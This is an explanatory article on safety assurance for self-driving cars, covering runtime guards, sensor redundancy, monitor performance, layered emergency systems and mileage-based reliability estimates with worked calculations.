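An oversensitive guard can be dangerous as well as annoying. If a guard checks 20 images per second and wrongly rejects one in 1,000, it raises 72 false alarms per hour. If the vehicle braked each time, drivers behind could run into it. Waiting for several alarms in a row has the same drawback as it did for the TIGARS golf cart. An attacker could also show the camera images that lower the guard's confidence, and so stop a supply vehicle without damaging it. The suggested response is to use simulation early in the design to study the balance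 between missed failures and false alarms in the vehicle as a whole.

Late recovery is easier to analyse. In the earlier braking example, the transport vehicle stopped three metres short of the person. If a slow guard added half a second, the vehicle would travel another 4.4 metres at 32 kilometres an hour and hit the person. Developers can limit how long a simple guard takes and measure the delay, so they may be able to remove this doubt completely. They would need to measure the whole sequence from image to braking, since the golf cart stopped late even when its lidar had detected the obstacle.

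The recovery can also be unsafe. The options in the templates include correcting the vehicle's course, continuing at lower speed, stopping temporarily and abandoning the journey. If every sensor fails, the vehicle needs an "eyes closed" strategy, such as slowing down and stopping. But it should not stop on a level crossing, and to pull off the road it has to know where the road ends. Some recovery actions therefore depend on the perception that has just failed. This weakens the assumption that conventional engineering is enough to support the recovery claim, even if the code that commands the brakes is conventional.

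### Five sensors and a shared blind spot

Another way to rely less on any single detector is to use several sensors and let the majority decide. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that five independent sensors, each with a recall of 0.9, give a majority verdict with a recall of 0.991. At least three of the five must detect the object:

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991

Suppose that 2 per cent of the objects on the road are of a kind missing from the training data, and all five sensors miss them. If recall is still 0.9 for the other objects and those misses are independent, the majority's recall is:

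0.98 × 0.991 ≈ 0.972

The share of missed objects has risen from about 0.9 to 2.8 per cent. Adding more sensors with the same blind spot could never raise recall above 0.98. This is a common-cause failure, and the team requires evidence about its possible sources before developers can claim the sensors are independent.

The report gives the same figure, 0.991, for the majority's precision, but this does not follow. Precision also depends on how often the sensors raise false alarms and whether those alarms coincide. Suppose a scene has 1,000 locations, 100 of which contain an object. Each sensor finds 90 of the objects and reports ten that do not exist, so its precision is 0.9. If the false alarms are independent, three sensors will almost never report the same nonexistent object, and the majority's precision is above 0.999. If all five sensors report the same ten posters as people, the majority's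 precision is about 0.91.

Sensors can also fail together without having an identical blind spot. One example claim in the templates is that a vehicle has a 2 per cent chance of being missed by two cameras that each have a recall of 0.85, since 0.15 × 0.15 is about 0.02. Suppose it rains 10 per cent of the time, and each camera misses 60 per cent of vehicles in rain but only 10 per cent in dry weather. Each still misses 15 per cent overall. But even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, the chance that both miss a vehicle is:

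0.1 × 0.6² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.045

This is twice the claimed figure. Bloomfield and colleagues expect errors in rain to be inconsistent and therefore easier to notice than a gap in the training data. That may be true, but rain can still invalidate the multiplication.

Experience with conventional software shows that separately developed programs do not fail independently. In the TIGARS project, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed experiments with programs that different people had written for the same task. On average, using two different programs made failure ten to 100 times less likely. If each program fails once in 10,000 demands, two independent programs would fail together once in 100 million demands, but with the improvement found in the experiments, they would fail together once in 100,000 to one million. Separate developers probably make similar mistakes because some parts of a problem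 are hard for everyone. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for critical engineering work, reports that software faults shared by identical copies are the main common-cause concern in digital nuclear control systems, where the established defence is to use different designs.

A sensor and its guard can also fail together if they share an input. A dirty lens can disable both if they depend on one camera, and a lost signal can disable both if they depend on satellite positioning. Under the templates, the two should use different kinds of input and run on separate computers. Developers should estimate any remaining dependence and include it in their confidence calculation. If it is small enough, they can then accept it as a residual doubt.

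### Runtime assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call a similar arrangement runtime assurance. It follows the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* traces to work by Sha in 2001. A monitor lets a complex controller operate until the system approaches the edge of its safe envelope, then switches control to a simpler, verified backup. *GURU* lists applications in flight control and spacecraft.

Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, ask whether runtime assurance would also work for learned components. Civil aviation assigns each function a development assurance level from A to E, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop it. Level A is the most demanding. Suppose the monitor, the switch and the backup all have to meet level A. Current practice would then allow a lower level for the learned function, but only under three conditions:

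- The learned function meets at least level C.
- The monitor correctly detects every failure condition of the learned function under all operating conditions.
- No failure of the learned function can make the monitor fail.

Fenn and colleagues think separating the components could satisfy the condition about monitor failure, but they consider it unclear whether the other two conditions are feasible. Detecting every failure condition is even harder than dealing with 99 failures in 100, the requirement in the transport vehicle example. Both are difficult because nobody can specify a check for surprises they have not thought of.

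They find the evidence that runtime assurance works in aviation compelling, but a learned detector lacks some of a flight controller's advantages. A flight controller can hand over to a simpler one that flies the aircraft less efficiently. Complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to a neural network, so a car's only fallback may be to brake.

The safety argument also depends on where developers draw the boundary around the learned function. If the monitor receives images that the detector's own software has already resized and cleaned up, a fault in that software could mislead both the monitor and the detector. The software would then need the same level of assurance as the monitor. Many monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs are also learned, including the one in SMIRK, a research system for pedestrian emergency braking.

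*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats runtime assurance as a way to use evidence from design and testing during operation, not as a source of new design evidence. The runtime thresholds come from test results, so they may not suit wheelchair users if the tests never included any. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing methods for driving concentrate on immediate safety, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and do not check whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. An army vehicle that always stopped safely but never delivered its load would meet the safety claim but fail its mission.

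### How often current monitors miss failures

Recent experiments give some idea of how well monitors work. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of YOLOv5 to find runways in synthetic images of landings. They tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. In 20.2 per cent of the images, the detector missed the runway, reported a false one or placed its box too inaccurately.

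They added three monitors that resemble the guards in the defence templates. A rule-based monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle. Another compared the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edge detail in each image with the training data. A third compared values inside the network with those from correct detections. Their published results imply these rates:

| Monitor | Share of errors missed | Share of correct results rejected |
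|---|---|---|
| Aircraft position and angle | 77% | 20% |
| Image properties | 80% | 19% |
| Values inside the network | 80% | 8% |
| All three together | 52% | 39% |

The monitor of image properties did little better than rejecting images at random. It rejected 19 per cent of correct results and caught 20 per cent of errors. Together, the three monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but mainly by rejecting many more images. Among the images that all three accepted, the detector was wrong on about 18 per cent, compared with 20 per cent without any monitor.

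The defence templates describe a measure for each side of this trade-off. The remaining error rate is the share of all inputs on which the system accepts a wrong answer, and the remaining accuracy rate is the share on which it accepts a right one. Some older methods for classifying German traffic signs had a remaining error rate below 0.1 per cent and a remaining accuracy rate above 80 per cent. For the runway detector with all three monitors, the rates were 10.5 and 48.7 per cent. Locating a runway precisely is harder than naming a sign, and a better detector would have left fewer errors to catch, so the comparison mainly shows that success on one task is poor evidence of success on another.

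The monitor of image properties rejected many more images when the researchers deliberately degraded them. With a small amount of random noise, it rejected almost every image, although the detector still handled 68 per cent of them correctly. With a moderate blur like frosted glass, it caught only about one in six of the detector's errors. A guard like this could keep a vehicle stationary because of harmless noise but let it drive with a blurred camera. Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors leave too little availability for safety-critical use.

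Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, found a similar weakness in monitors for person detectors. They ran YOLOv8 on ordinary photographs and tested whether three standard methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs could predict which images contained a missed person. The methods scored between 52 and 54 per cent, where guessing scores 50. These methods flag unusual images, but a detector can also miss people in typical ones, for example because someone is small or partly hidden.

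The researchers then trained a monitor directly on examples of the detector's successes and failures. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a large general-purpose vision network. With the monitor set to reject about 5 per cent of safe images, the detector's recall for people in the accepted images rose from 64.3 to 84.5 per cent. Recall rose because the monitor rejected many of the images containing people the detector had missed. It did not locate those people, so their safety would depend on what the vehicle did next.

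The improvement was much smaller on unfamiliar images, which included cartoons, sketches, tattoos and bad weather. Average recall rose from 29.1 to 34.2 per cent. For bad weather, the category most relevant to driving, it rose from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. The results do not support the paper's conclusion that the monitor also achieves 85 per cent recall on unfamiliar images.

Because this monitor is a learned component, it would break the templates' rule against machine learning in guards. Developers would need a separate argument about its training data and performance, and would need to recheck the monitor whenever they retrained the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues also trained the monitor on photographs from the same collection as the detector, so both could fail on a kind of person missing from that collection.

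## A self-driving car with independent safety and emergency systems

In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) propose a self-driving car with two kinds of guard, one that uses machine learning and one that does not. The learned guard can miss the same things as the detector it guards, and the other has only crude information about the road. The paper is short and conceptual, and condenses part of a longer technical report. It explains what each layer of protection would have to achieve, but contains no completed assurance case and no evidence from a car built this way.

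### Perception builds a model and action plans with it

Any system that acts on the world needs a model of it to predict what its actions will do. For a simple controller, engineers can work out the model in advance as a few equations and build it into the control rules. A self-driving car has to build most of its model of the road layout, other road users and obstructions while it drives.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore divide the car into a perception system, which builds a world model from sensor data, and an action system, which uses that world model to choose manoeuvres. Both may use machine learning, but the action system is easier to guard because conventional software can simulate a proposed manoeuvre in the world model and reject it if the simulated car hits something.

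This check provides only conditional assurance, because the guard depends on the same model as the planner. Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020), in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, state the missing condition. If M is the model and W is the real world, then for every action a that the car might take:

a is safe in M ⇒ a is safe in W

They call a model with this property "safely approximate". The reverse need not hold, so a model can contain errors that only make the car more cautious. In an assurance case, this property would be the side claim that justifies applying the guard's calculation to the real road.

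Suppose the model represents a cardboard box as empty and the planner decides to drive over it. The guard simulates the manoeuvre with an empty box and approves it. If the box actually holds an engine block, the car crashes even though the guard's software has no fault. A second guard that used the same model would approve the manoeuvre too.

A fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018 shows how a model can be wrong even when the sensors detect someone. An Uber test car hit a pedestrian whom its radar had detected 5.6 seconds earlier. According to Jha and colleagues, the software kept changing its classification of her between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown". After each change, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it never established where she was going. A guard that checked the car's plan against this model would have had no reliable prediction of her path.

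For some errors, the guard can allow a margin. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) represents perception as the true environment W plus an error ε:

PEM(W) = W + ε

For its perception error model (PEM), the paper considers measurement noise, bounded bias and random jumps. If developers could show that the car never misplaces an object by more than two metres, the guard could keep an extra two metres from every object in the car's model of its surroundings. That margin would not protect a pedestrian whom the detector had missed, because the pedestrian would not be in the model.

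Jha and colleagues argue that a separate model for the guard, if built with conventional software, would probably be less accurate than the main one and cause false alarms. If it were just as accurate, the main system could use it too. A separate model built with machine learning would need its own assurance and would probably receive less development effort than the main one. Jha and colleagues therefore prefer to assure the model that the guard uses. Bloomfield and Rushby also consider guards so simple that they barely need a model.

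### Three responses to a cardboard box

The simplest guard resembles the automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars, which combines a basic sensor such as radar with control rules based on vehicle dynamics. Engineers can provide strong assurance for it within a very small operational design domain (µODD). The paper's example is "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph".

An emergency brake can intervene too late for a gentle response, so Bloomfield and Rushby place a learned safety system between it and the primary system. Each layer responds differently to an object that the primary system classifies as a cardboard box:

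| Layer | Response to the object | What the layer contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Primary system | Prepares to drive over it | Normal driving towards the destination |
| Safety system | Treats it as a possible hazard and changes lanes early | Fewer demands on the emergency brake |
| Emergency brake | Treats it as an unclassified obstruction and brakes hard | Safety within its µODD |

The strong safety claim is about the emergency brake. The safety case does not need to claim that the primary system always recognises boxes correctly, and the safety system only has to make emergency braking less frequent, not ensure safety.

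The claim about the safety system still has to include a time or distance. In an invented example, the car travels at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour). The emergency brake takes half a second to react and then slows the car by 8 metres per second squared, so the car needs this distance to stop:

0.5 × 30 + 30² / (2 × 8) ≈ 71 metres

If a gentle lane change takes four seconds, the car travels 120 metres in that time. The safety system must therefore detect the box more than 120 metres away, and the car needs a free lane to move into. Detecting the box at 80 metres would not prevent the emergency stop, although it might count as a success in a test of the detector.

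The narrower claim needs less evidence. Suppose the primary system heads for a dangerous obstacle once in 1,000 hours, and the safety system handles nine out of ten of these cases. The emergency brake then has to act once in 10,000 hours. To claim at least 90 per cent success with 95 per cent confidence, the developers need 29 randomly chosen cases without a failure, instead of the 299 needed for the transport vehicle's monitor.

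### What could defeat the layered argument

The most obvious concern about the emergency brake is a false alarm, in which it acts outside its µODD or interrupts the primary system while that system is already avoiding the obstacle in another way. Jha and colleagues give a similar example, in which the primary system moves over to give a cyclist more room and an independent lane-keeping function steers the car back towards the cyclist.

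Even a justified emergency stop can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose another driver follows the car at the same speed, 45 metres behind. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so needs 120 metres to stop. The car stops within 56 metres of starting to brake, which leaves the driver only 101 metres, so they hit it. If the car had braked at 3 metres per second squared, it would have travelled 150 metres and the driver could have stopped in time.

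The emergency brake could satisfy its claim about forward collisions and still cause this crash. The safety case for the whole car therefore also needs a claim that the danger from emergency stops is tolerable. The safety system supports that claim by making the stops rarer.

A single emergency brake also leaves other situations unprotected. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several emergency systems, each designed for one µODD, such as highway driving or city traffic. Leaving them all active could cause too many false alarms, so a selector would switch between them or disable the unsuitable ones. The selector would probably need machine learning to recognise the current µODD, but Bloomfield and Rushby think this task is simple enough that direct assurance of the learned component may be adequate.

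This makes the strong safety claim depend on a learned component again. If the selector mistakes a city street for a highway and disables the city brake, the assurance for that brake is irrelevant. Developers could make the selector leave both brakes active whenever it is uncertain, and accept more false alarms. They would then have to show that the selector is rarely both confident and wrong. The runway and road experiments with confidence measures give little reason to assume this.

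Correlated errors are harder to deal with. Bloomfield and Rushby think it reasonable to suppose that the safety system's different model will make it fail "somewhat independently" of the primary system. They acknowledge that, although diversity generally improves reliability, its benefit in any particular case is hard to demonstrate or estimate. The layers also have to work well together, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend developing them as a whole. That may weaken diversity, because a single team could build the same mistaken assumption into every layer.

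Adding the safety system also changes the cases the emergency brake has to handle. Suppose that without the safety system, the brake would face 100 dangerous obstacles and miss one because it reflects radar weakly, a failure rate of 1 per cent. If the safety system deals with 90 of the obstacles but also misses the weak reflector, the brake faces only ten and still misses one, so its failure rate rises to 10 per cent. The number of collisions with obstacles has not changed, although the brake acts far less often. Developers could not multiply the new demand rate by the old failure rate, because the obstacles left for the brake are harder than average.

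### Predictive processing

Because simple guards give only crude protection, Bloomfield and Rushby regard an assured world model as the better long-term solution. They suggest building it by predictive processing, in which the car predicts its sensor data and uses the errors to correct its model. Conventional perception infers objects from images, but different scenes can produce similar images. Predictive processing mostly works in the other direction:

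1. The car uses its world model to predict what the sensors will report next, for example where the lane markings will appear.
2. The sensor software uses the prediction to guide its search and reports the difference, known as the prediction error.
3. If the error is small, the car makes a small adjustment to its model.
4. If the error is large, which Jha and colleagues call a surprise, another level of software looks for the cause and decides how to respond.

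They compare this to a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity. For a single distance, the filter calculates:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K = prediction variance / (prediction variance + measurement variance)

Suppose the model predicts that the car ahead is 40 metres away, with a variance of 1, and the radar measures 44 metres, with a variance of 4. The Kalman gain, K, is 0.2, so the new estimate is 40.8 metres. A reading of 60 metres would be about nine standard deviations from the prediction. The car should investigate such a reading before using it to update the model.

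Predictive processing extends this idea to types of object and their likely movements. If a detection might be a cyclist or a pedestrian, the car can keep a model of each. Cyclists usually move with the traffic and pedestrians usually cross it, so one model will soon predict the next positions better. In the Arizona crash, this could have let the car keep track of the pedestrian's path without first classifying her.

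The second level responds to a surprise by adjusting the sensors or their interpretation, adjusting the model, or changing the car's situation. For example, it might ignore a radar for a few frames, rebuild the model, or move the car into a lorry's shadow when the sun dazzles its cameras. It can also try to prevent surprises. If a lorry blocks the view, it can add a low-probability "ghost" vehicle behind the lorry, so that the planner allows for a hidden vehicle.

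*A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2022) also proposes a two-level system, based on theories that distinguish fast, unconscious human thinking from slow deliberation. Jha and colleagues note that their own design resembles human perception but justify it on engineering grounds.

### An argument for the world model

Jha and colleagues outline an assurance case with two main branches. The first has to show that small prediction errors guarantee a safely approximate model, and the second that the car's responses to large errors keep the model safely approximate.

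A system that cannot detect red cars would defeat the first branch. Its model contains no red cars, so it predicts that it will detect none, and the prediction error stays small until the car hits one. Developers therefore have to rule out such systematic faults before deployment. The proposed test feeds sensor data from a simulated world to the perception system and compares the resulting model with that world. The test's proposers think a few million simulated miles, some with rain and fog, could provide reasonable assurance.

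Unlike counting crashes, this test can reveal a wrong model even when the car happens to drive safely. But the simulator needs its own justification, as it did in TIGARS. If the simulated red cars are easier to detect than real ones, the perception system could pass despite having the fault.

The second branch assumes that local faults are brief and that different kinds of sensor fail independently. For instance, sun that dazzles the cameras may not affect the radar. The argument also relies on the second level making the model more conservative. That seems right for ghost vehicles, which reduce the planner's options, but less convincing for another of the paper's examples. A camera detects a bicycle on a motorway, and the second level classifies it as a picture on the back of a van because the rules forbid bicycles there. If a cyclist has broken the rule, this removes a real cyclist from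 the model. The planner may still avoid the supposed van, but it could badly misjudge the cyclist's size and speed.

### How much experimental support exists

The 2020 paper contains no mathematics or case study. In his SRI overview, Rushby calls his proposals for assuring autonomous systems "highly speculative". In a talk with the same title as the paper, Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2022) said the approach still needed experimental validation, though Jha and others had produced some.

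In *Runtime Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks Using Top-Down Context Models*, Roy, Cobb and colleagues built a monitor with two layers inspired by predictive processing and tested the layers separately on still images.

The first layer compares the network's internal features, and the features that most influenced its answer, with those from the training data. The researchers tested it on five pairs of image collections. The network had trained on only one collection in each pair. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, the layer rejected between 84 and 98 per cent of unfamiliar ones. It did better than the strongest earlier method on three pairs and worse on two.

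The second layer checks whether an object fits its surroundings. The researchers tested it on 106,060 images they created containing out-of-place objects, such as an elephant. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the layer scored 0.98 at ranking out-of-place objects above ordinary ones. The baseline, the network's ordinary confidence value, scored 0.043, which means it ranked almost everything backwards. Reversing its order would give about 0.957, so the improvement is much smaller than the difference between 0.043 and 0.98.

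Using context may also be dangerous in driving. It raised the share of ordinary objects that the network labelled correctly from 77 to 98 per cent, but reduced the share for out-of-place objects from 69 to 30 per cent. Roy and colleagues treat the low accuracy as consistent with the monitor's surprise, since the monitor should then warn that the label is unreliable. However, the car would still have to respond safely without a reliable label, and a correct label could matter most when an object is in an unexpected place, such as a mattress on a motorway.

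These experiments support the idea that context can help detect unusual inputs. They do not test whether a car can predict successive sensor readings, maintain an accurate model of traffic or recover from a surprise. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that other researchers have used learned models to detect surprising behaviour in traffic recorded by Waymo vehicles. That work is closer to driving, but it examines what other road users do rather than whether the car has perceived them correctly.

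Better prediction may not be enough for assurance. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) points out that a model can learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without representing how losing visibility affects the car's ability to drive safely. Developers need the second kind of knowledge for a safety case because they have to justify when the car should slow down or stop. In *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) propose a formal causal model of the conditions for safe operation, which people could interpret and software could check. Such a model could make the car's operating limits explicit, but the car would still need reliable sensors to tell whether it was within them.

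### Guarding learned components or assuring them directly

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two positions on AI assurance. The dependability perspective, which they mostly favour, holds that critical systems require near-complete understanding, that learned components cannot meet this standard, and that developers should therefore place guards outside those components. The trustworthiness perspective holds that developers can obtain some direct assurance from how they build, analyse, test or restrict a learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both and describe a spectrum between them.

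As AI takes over more of a system, developers tend to put more effort into making the AI itself trustworthy ("safe AI") and less into the surrounding engineering ("safe use of AI"). In their October 2025 position paper, Bloomfield and Rushby argue against this shift because nobody knows exactly how the learned components work, so efforts to make them trustworthy typically provide little credible assurance. A self-driving car still contains plenty of conventional engineering, so its designers can treat the learned parts as untrusted black boxes and check them at runtime.

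This approach also makes it easier to decide how much assurance is needed, because developers can identify the hazards of a particular car on particular roads and work out what each part must achieve. Bloomfield and Rushby want regulators to assess deployed systems in their setting rather than focus on the AI model. They also want regulators to encourage or require external monitoring, diverse components and fail-safe mechanisms.

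Rueß and Burton (2022) argue in *Safe AI* that conventional safety engineering assumes a human who can take over, predictable behaviour, a well-defined operating context and complete specifications. They say autonomous AI systems violate these assumptions. Their main example is an emergency brake that uses machine learning to perceive the road and must act faster than a person could. They propose identifying the sources of uncertainty in the environment, the training data and the network's behaviour, then reducing them to acceptable levels.

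For the brake, they define a set S of known safe states and require that braking keeps the car within it:

EB(S) ⊆ S

Here EB(S) contains every state that emergency braking can produce from a state in S. Engineers may be able to prove this for the car's motion, but the car also has to determine its state from uncertain sensor data. Rueß and Burton therefore want confidence values for the position and movement of each relevant object. They acknowledge that the field is immature and that many of their claims need further support or refutation.

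Their argument rebuts part of the case for external guards, because a guard also depends on its designers' assumptions about the road. But it does not show that uncertainty estimates are good enough to replace guards. In the earlier test on tattoos, one detector's accuracy fell sharply while its estimated uncertainty barely changed.

*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) analyses why assurance arguments for autonomous systems remain uncertain. It suggests additions to conventional methods that together may go only "some way" towards reducing that uncertainty. SMIRK, a research system that brakes automatically for pedestrians, is a more concrete example of direct assurance because its developers published a complete safety case for its learned detector.

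How far external guards can replace direct assurance depends on the hazard. Radar can detect many obstacles without identifying them, but it cannot tell whether a traffic light is red. A guard against running red lights would need a camera and a way to interpret its images, or a signal from the traffic light. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that guards may need AI for perception, and they recommend AI-based checkers that are diverse and "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". To show that a learned checker is more reliable, its developers would need direct evidence of how it performs on the road.

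## Failure rates estimated from road miles and operating conditions

Developers often summarise road performance as a rate, such as crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the United States have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. In his overview for SRI, Rushby says self-driving cars should do better and suggests a target of 5 per billion. At 20 miles an hour, that is one fatal accident in 10 million hours, about 100 times more lenient than the standard for airliners.

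The calculation used for the red-light test also gives the distance needed to claim this with 95 per cent confidence. If the car has no fatal accidents in n miles, n must satisfy:

(1 − 0.000000005)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This takes about 600 million miles without a fatal accident, or about 950 million with one. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) applies the same reasoning to a human rate of about one fatal accident in 250 million kilometres. Developers would need about 750 million kilometres without a fatal accident just to show that a car is no worse than a human driver.

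*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's fleet had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. Waymo's *Safety Impact* gives a total of 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. At that pace, about 100 million miles in six months, the whole fleet would need three years to drive 600 million miles.

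### How prior confidence reduces the mileage

Other reasons to trust a design can make up for limited testing, as they do with airliners. Conservative Bayesian inference quantifies the value of those reasons. Rushby credits the result to Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, and considers it the best available explanation of how assurance works.

Suppose the assessors give probability p to the system having no faults, in which case it never fails. If it does have faults, it fails on each demand (a mile or an hour of driving, say) with an unknown probability q. After m demands without a failure, the chance that it survives n more is:

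[p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^(m+n)] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^m]

The denominator is the probability of passing the first m demands, and the numerator is the probability of passing all m + n. Since q is unknown, the assessors use the value that gives the lowest result. No mixture of values of q gives a lower one.

When p = 0.9 and n = 10m, the worst value of q is about one failure in 4m demands. A system with that failure rate has a 78 per cent chance of passing the test of m demands and only an 8 per cent chance of surviving the next 10m. If q were much higher, a faulty system would almost certainly have failed during the test, and if it were much lower, the system would probably survive the next 10m demands as well. At the worst value of q, the formula gives about 0.927.

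If assessors are 90 per cent sure that a system has no faults, and it has run for 60 million miles without a failure, the chance that it survives another 600 million is at least 92.7 per cent. If they had no such confidence and treated every value of q as equally likely, the chance would be about 9 per cent. Once the system has completed those further miles without a failure, the operator can repeat the calculation and look ten times further ahead again. Rushby uses this reasoning to explain how a small number of aircraft can gradually become a large fleet.

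### When the prior is wrong or the conditions change

The multiplier depends heavily on p. For the same test and the same tenfold future, the worst cases are:

| Prior probability of no faults | Lowest chance of surviving 10m more demands |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0 |

A learned detector belongs in the last row because it is known to make mistakes. Rushby accepts that self-driving cars will sometimes fail, and that prior confidence in them will be lower than in conventional systems. The method therefore needs a different kind of prior. In the version in Bloomfield and colleagues' defence templates, developers state how confident they are that the failure rate is below some value. They also set a lower limit on the rate, since even perfect software cannot prevent every mechanical failure. They then assume the worst prior that fits both statements.

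Suppose the developers are 90 per cent confident that their car has at most 0.05 fatal accidents per billion miles, a hundredth of Rushby's target. In the worst case, the remaining 10 per cent of probability is on a rate just above the target. The odds that the car meets the target then start at 9 to 1, and 95 per cent confidence requires 19 to 1. Each mile without a fatal accident raises the odds only slightly, because a car that just misses the target would also complete almost every mile without one, but 151 million such miles are enough. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports a similar saving for a target close to the human rate, with 69 million miles needed instead of 275 million.

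If the evidence justifies only 50 per cent prior confidence, the requirement rises from 151 million miles to 595 million, and the method saves almost no driving. The developers therefore need a separate argument for 90 per cent prior confidence, based on evidence such as component tests and an analysis of the guards. They cannot base it on the same road miles, because that would count those miles twice.

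An accident also weakens a case more if its prior is optimistic. In this example, a fatal accident is 100 times more likely if the car just misses the target than if it has the low rate the developers expected, so one accident divides the odds in favor of the low rate by 100. The developers would then need at least 1.08 billion miles, more than the 950 million they would have needed without a prior. When *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* assumed 43 fatal accidents, conservative Bayesian inference required 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods. All the methods gave distances that the paper calls prohibitively high.

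The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays the same. Suppose a car drives its m miles in dry weather and has a fault that appears only in rain. The test says nothing about that fault, so for n wet miles the formula becomes:

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

This can fall as low as p. If the developers studied the design mainly for dry roads, their confidence that it has no faults in rain might be only 50 per cent, and no number of miles driven on dry roads would increase that confidence.

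New software creates a similar problem, because Bloomfield and colleagues require all the testing behind a reliability claim to use the same version. For conventional software, engineers can sometimes predict a new version's failure rate from the trend across earlier versions, although the trend can reverse and they still need some road tests. Bloomfield and colleagues think carrying results over between versions is probably infeasible for learned components, because nobody can explain what has changed inside them. In the school bus case, Waymo began replacing a release about two months after deploying it widely. At the fleet's pace in early 2026, two months would provide about 34 million miles. Even with no fatal accidents, those miles would support Rushby's target with only 16 per cent confidence.

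### Whether a disengagement can stand for a crash

Because fatal accidents are rare, developers look for more common events that might predict them. One candidate is the disengagement, in which a test vehicle stops driving itself and a backup driver takes over. California requires companies to report disengagements on its public roads. A disengagement is automatic when the system detects a failure or cannot decide what to do, and manual when the driver takes over because they think the situation is becoming dangerous.

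In one of their example claims about a whole vehicle, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest, from 110 disengagements in 1.4 million miles, that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95 per cent confidence. They do not show the calculation, but a standard one gives the same answer. If the expected number of events were 129, there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing 110 or fewer. They also mention a rate of 76 disengagements per million miles, which probably comes from the same data and implies a distance of 1.45 million miles before rounding. Dividing 129 by 1.45 gives 89.

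The figure is therefore an upper bound on disengagements. Using it as a bound on crashes requires a side claim that the car, without its backup driver, would crash no more often than it disengaged during the tests. That may well be true, since many disengagements are harmless. Waymo simulated manual disengagements and found that about one in five would have ended in a collision. If the same share applied to all 110 disengagements, the car would have had 22 collisions, or about 15 per million miles. But the simulations did not cover automatic disengagements, and the data would not include failures that neither the system nor the driver noticed.

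Even if the side claim holds, the result is of little use for a safety case. A footnote to the example gives the American rate for conventional vehicles as about two crashes per million miles, so the claim would allow a car that crashed more than 40 times as often. An appendix to the same document gives a rate of 4.7. Counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes can explain part of such a difference. According to Waymo, the 5.9 million crashes that American police recorded in 2022 involved 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A single company's fleet normally contributes one vehicle to each crash, so it is fairer to compare its crash rate with the rate for crashed vehicles.

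Changes in the disengagement rate are hard to interpret too. The lowest rate for any company fell from 195 per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019, but the reports do not show what kinds of road the cars used. Disengagements are less frequent per mile on motorways than on crowded city streets. Drivers also intervene less as they come to trust the car, even if the software has not changed. Some companies leave out manual disengagements that they consider unnecessary. A developer could also lower its rate by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous without making the car safer.

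Developers with full access to the test records could address some of these defeaters by planning the mix of roads, accounting for the drivers' experience and tracing each disengagement to a component. Bloomfield and colleagues still doubt that such a test programme could be large enough to support a reliability claim by itself.

### Crash records from cars without drivers

Driverless cars provide more direct evidence, because nobody has to guess what would have happened if a backup driver had not intervened. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues published a peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the cars had 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between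 vehicles at intersections.

Waymo now applies the same method to its 271.3 million miles. It counts the crashes it reported to NHTSA under the Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving, whoever was at fault. The figures for human drivers come from police records for the same areas, excluding freeways, and Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Because drivers do not report every crash, Waymo assumes that police records omit 32 per cent of injury crashes.

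| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

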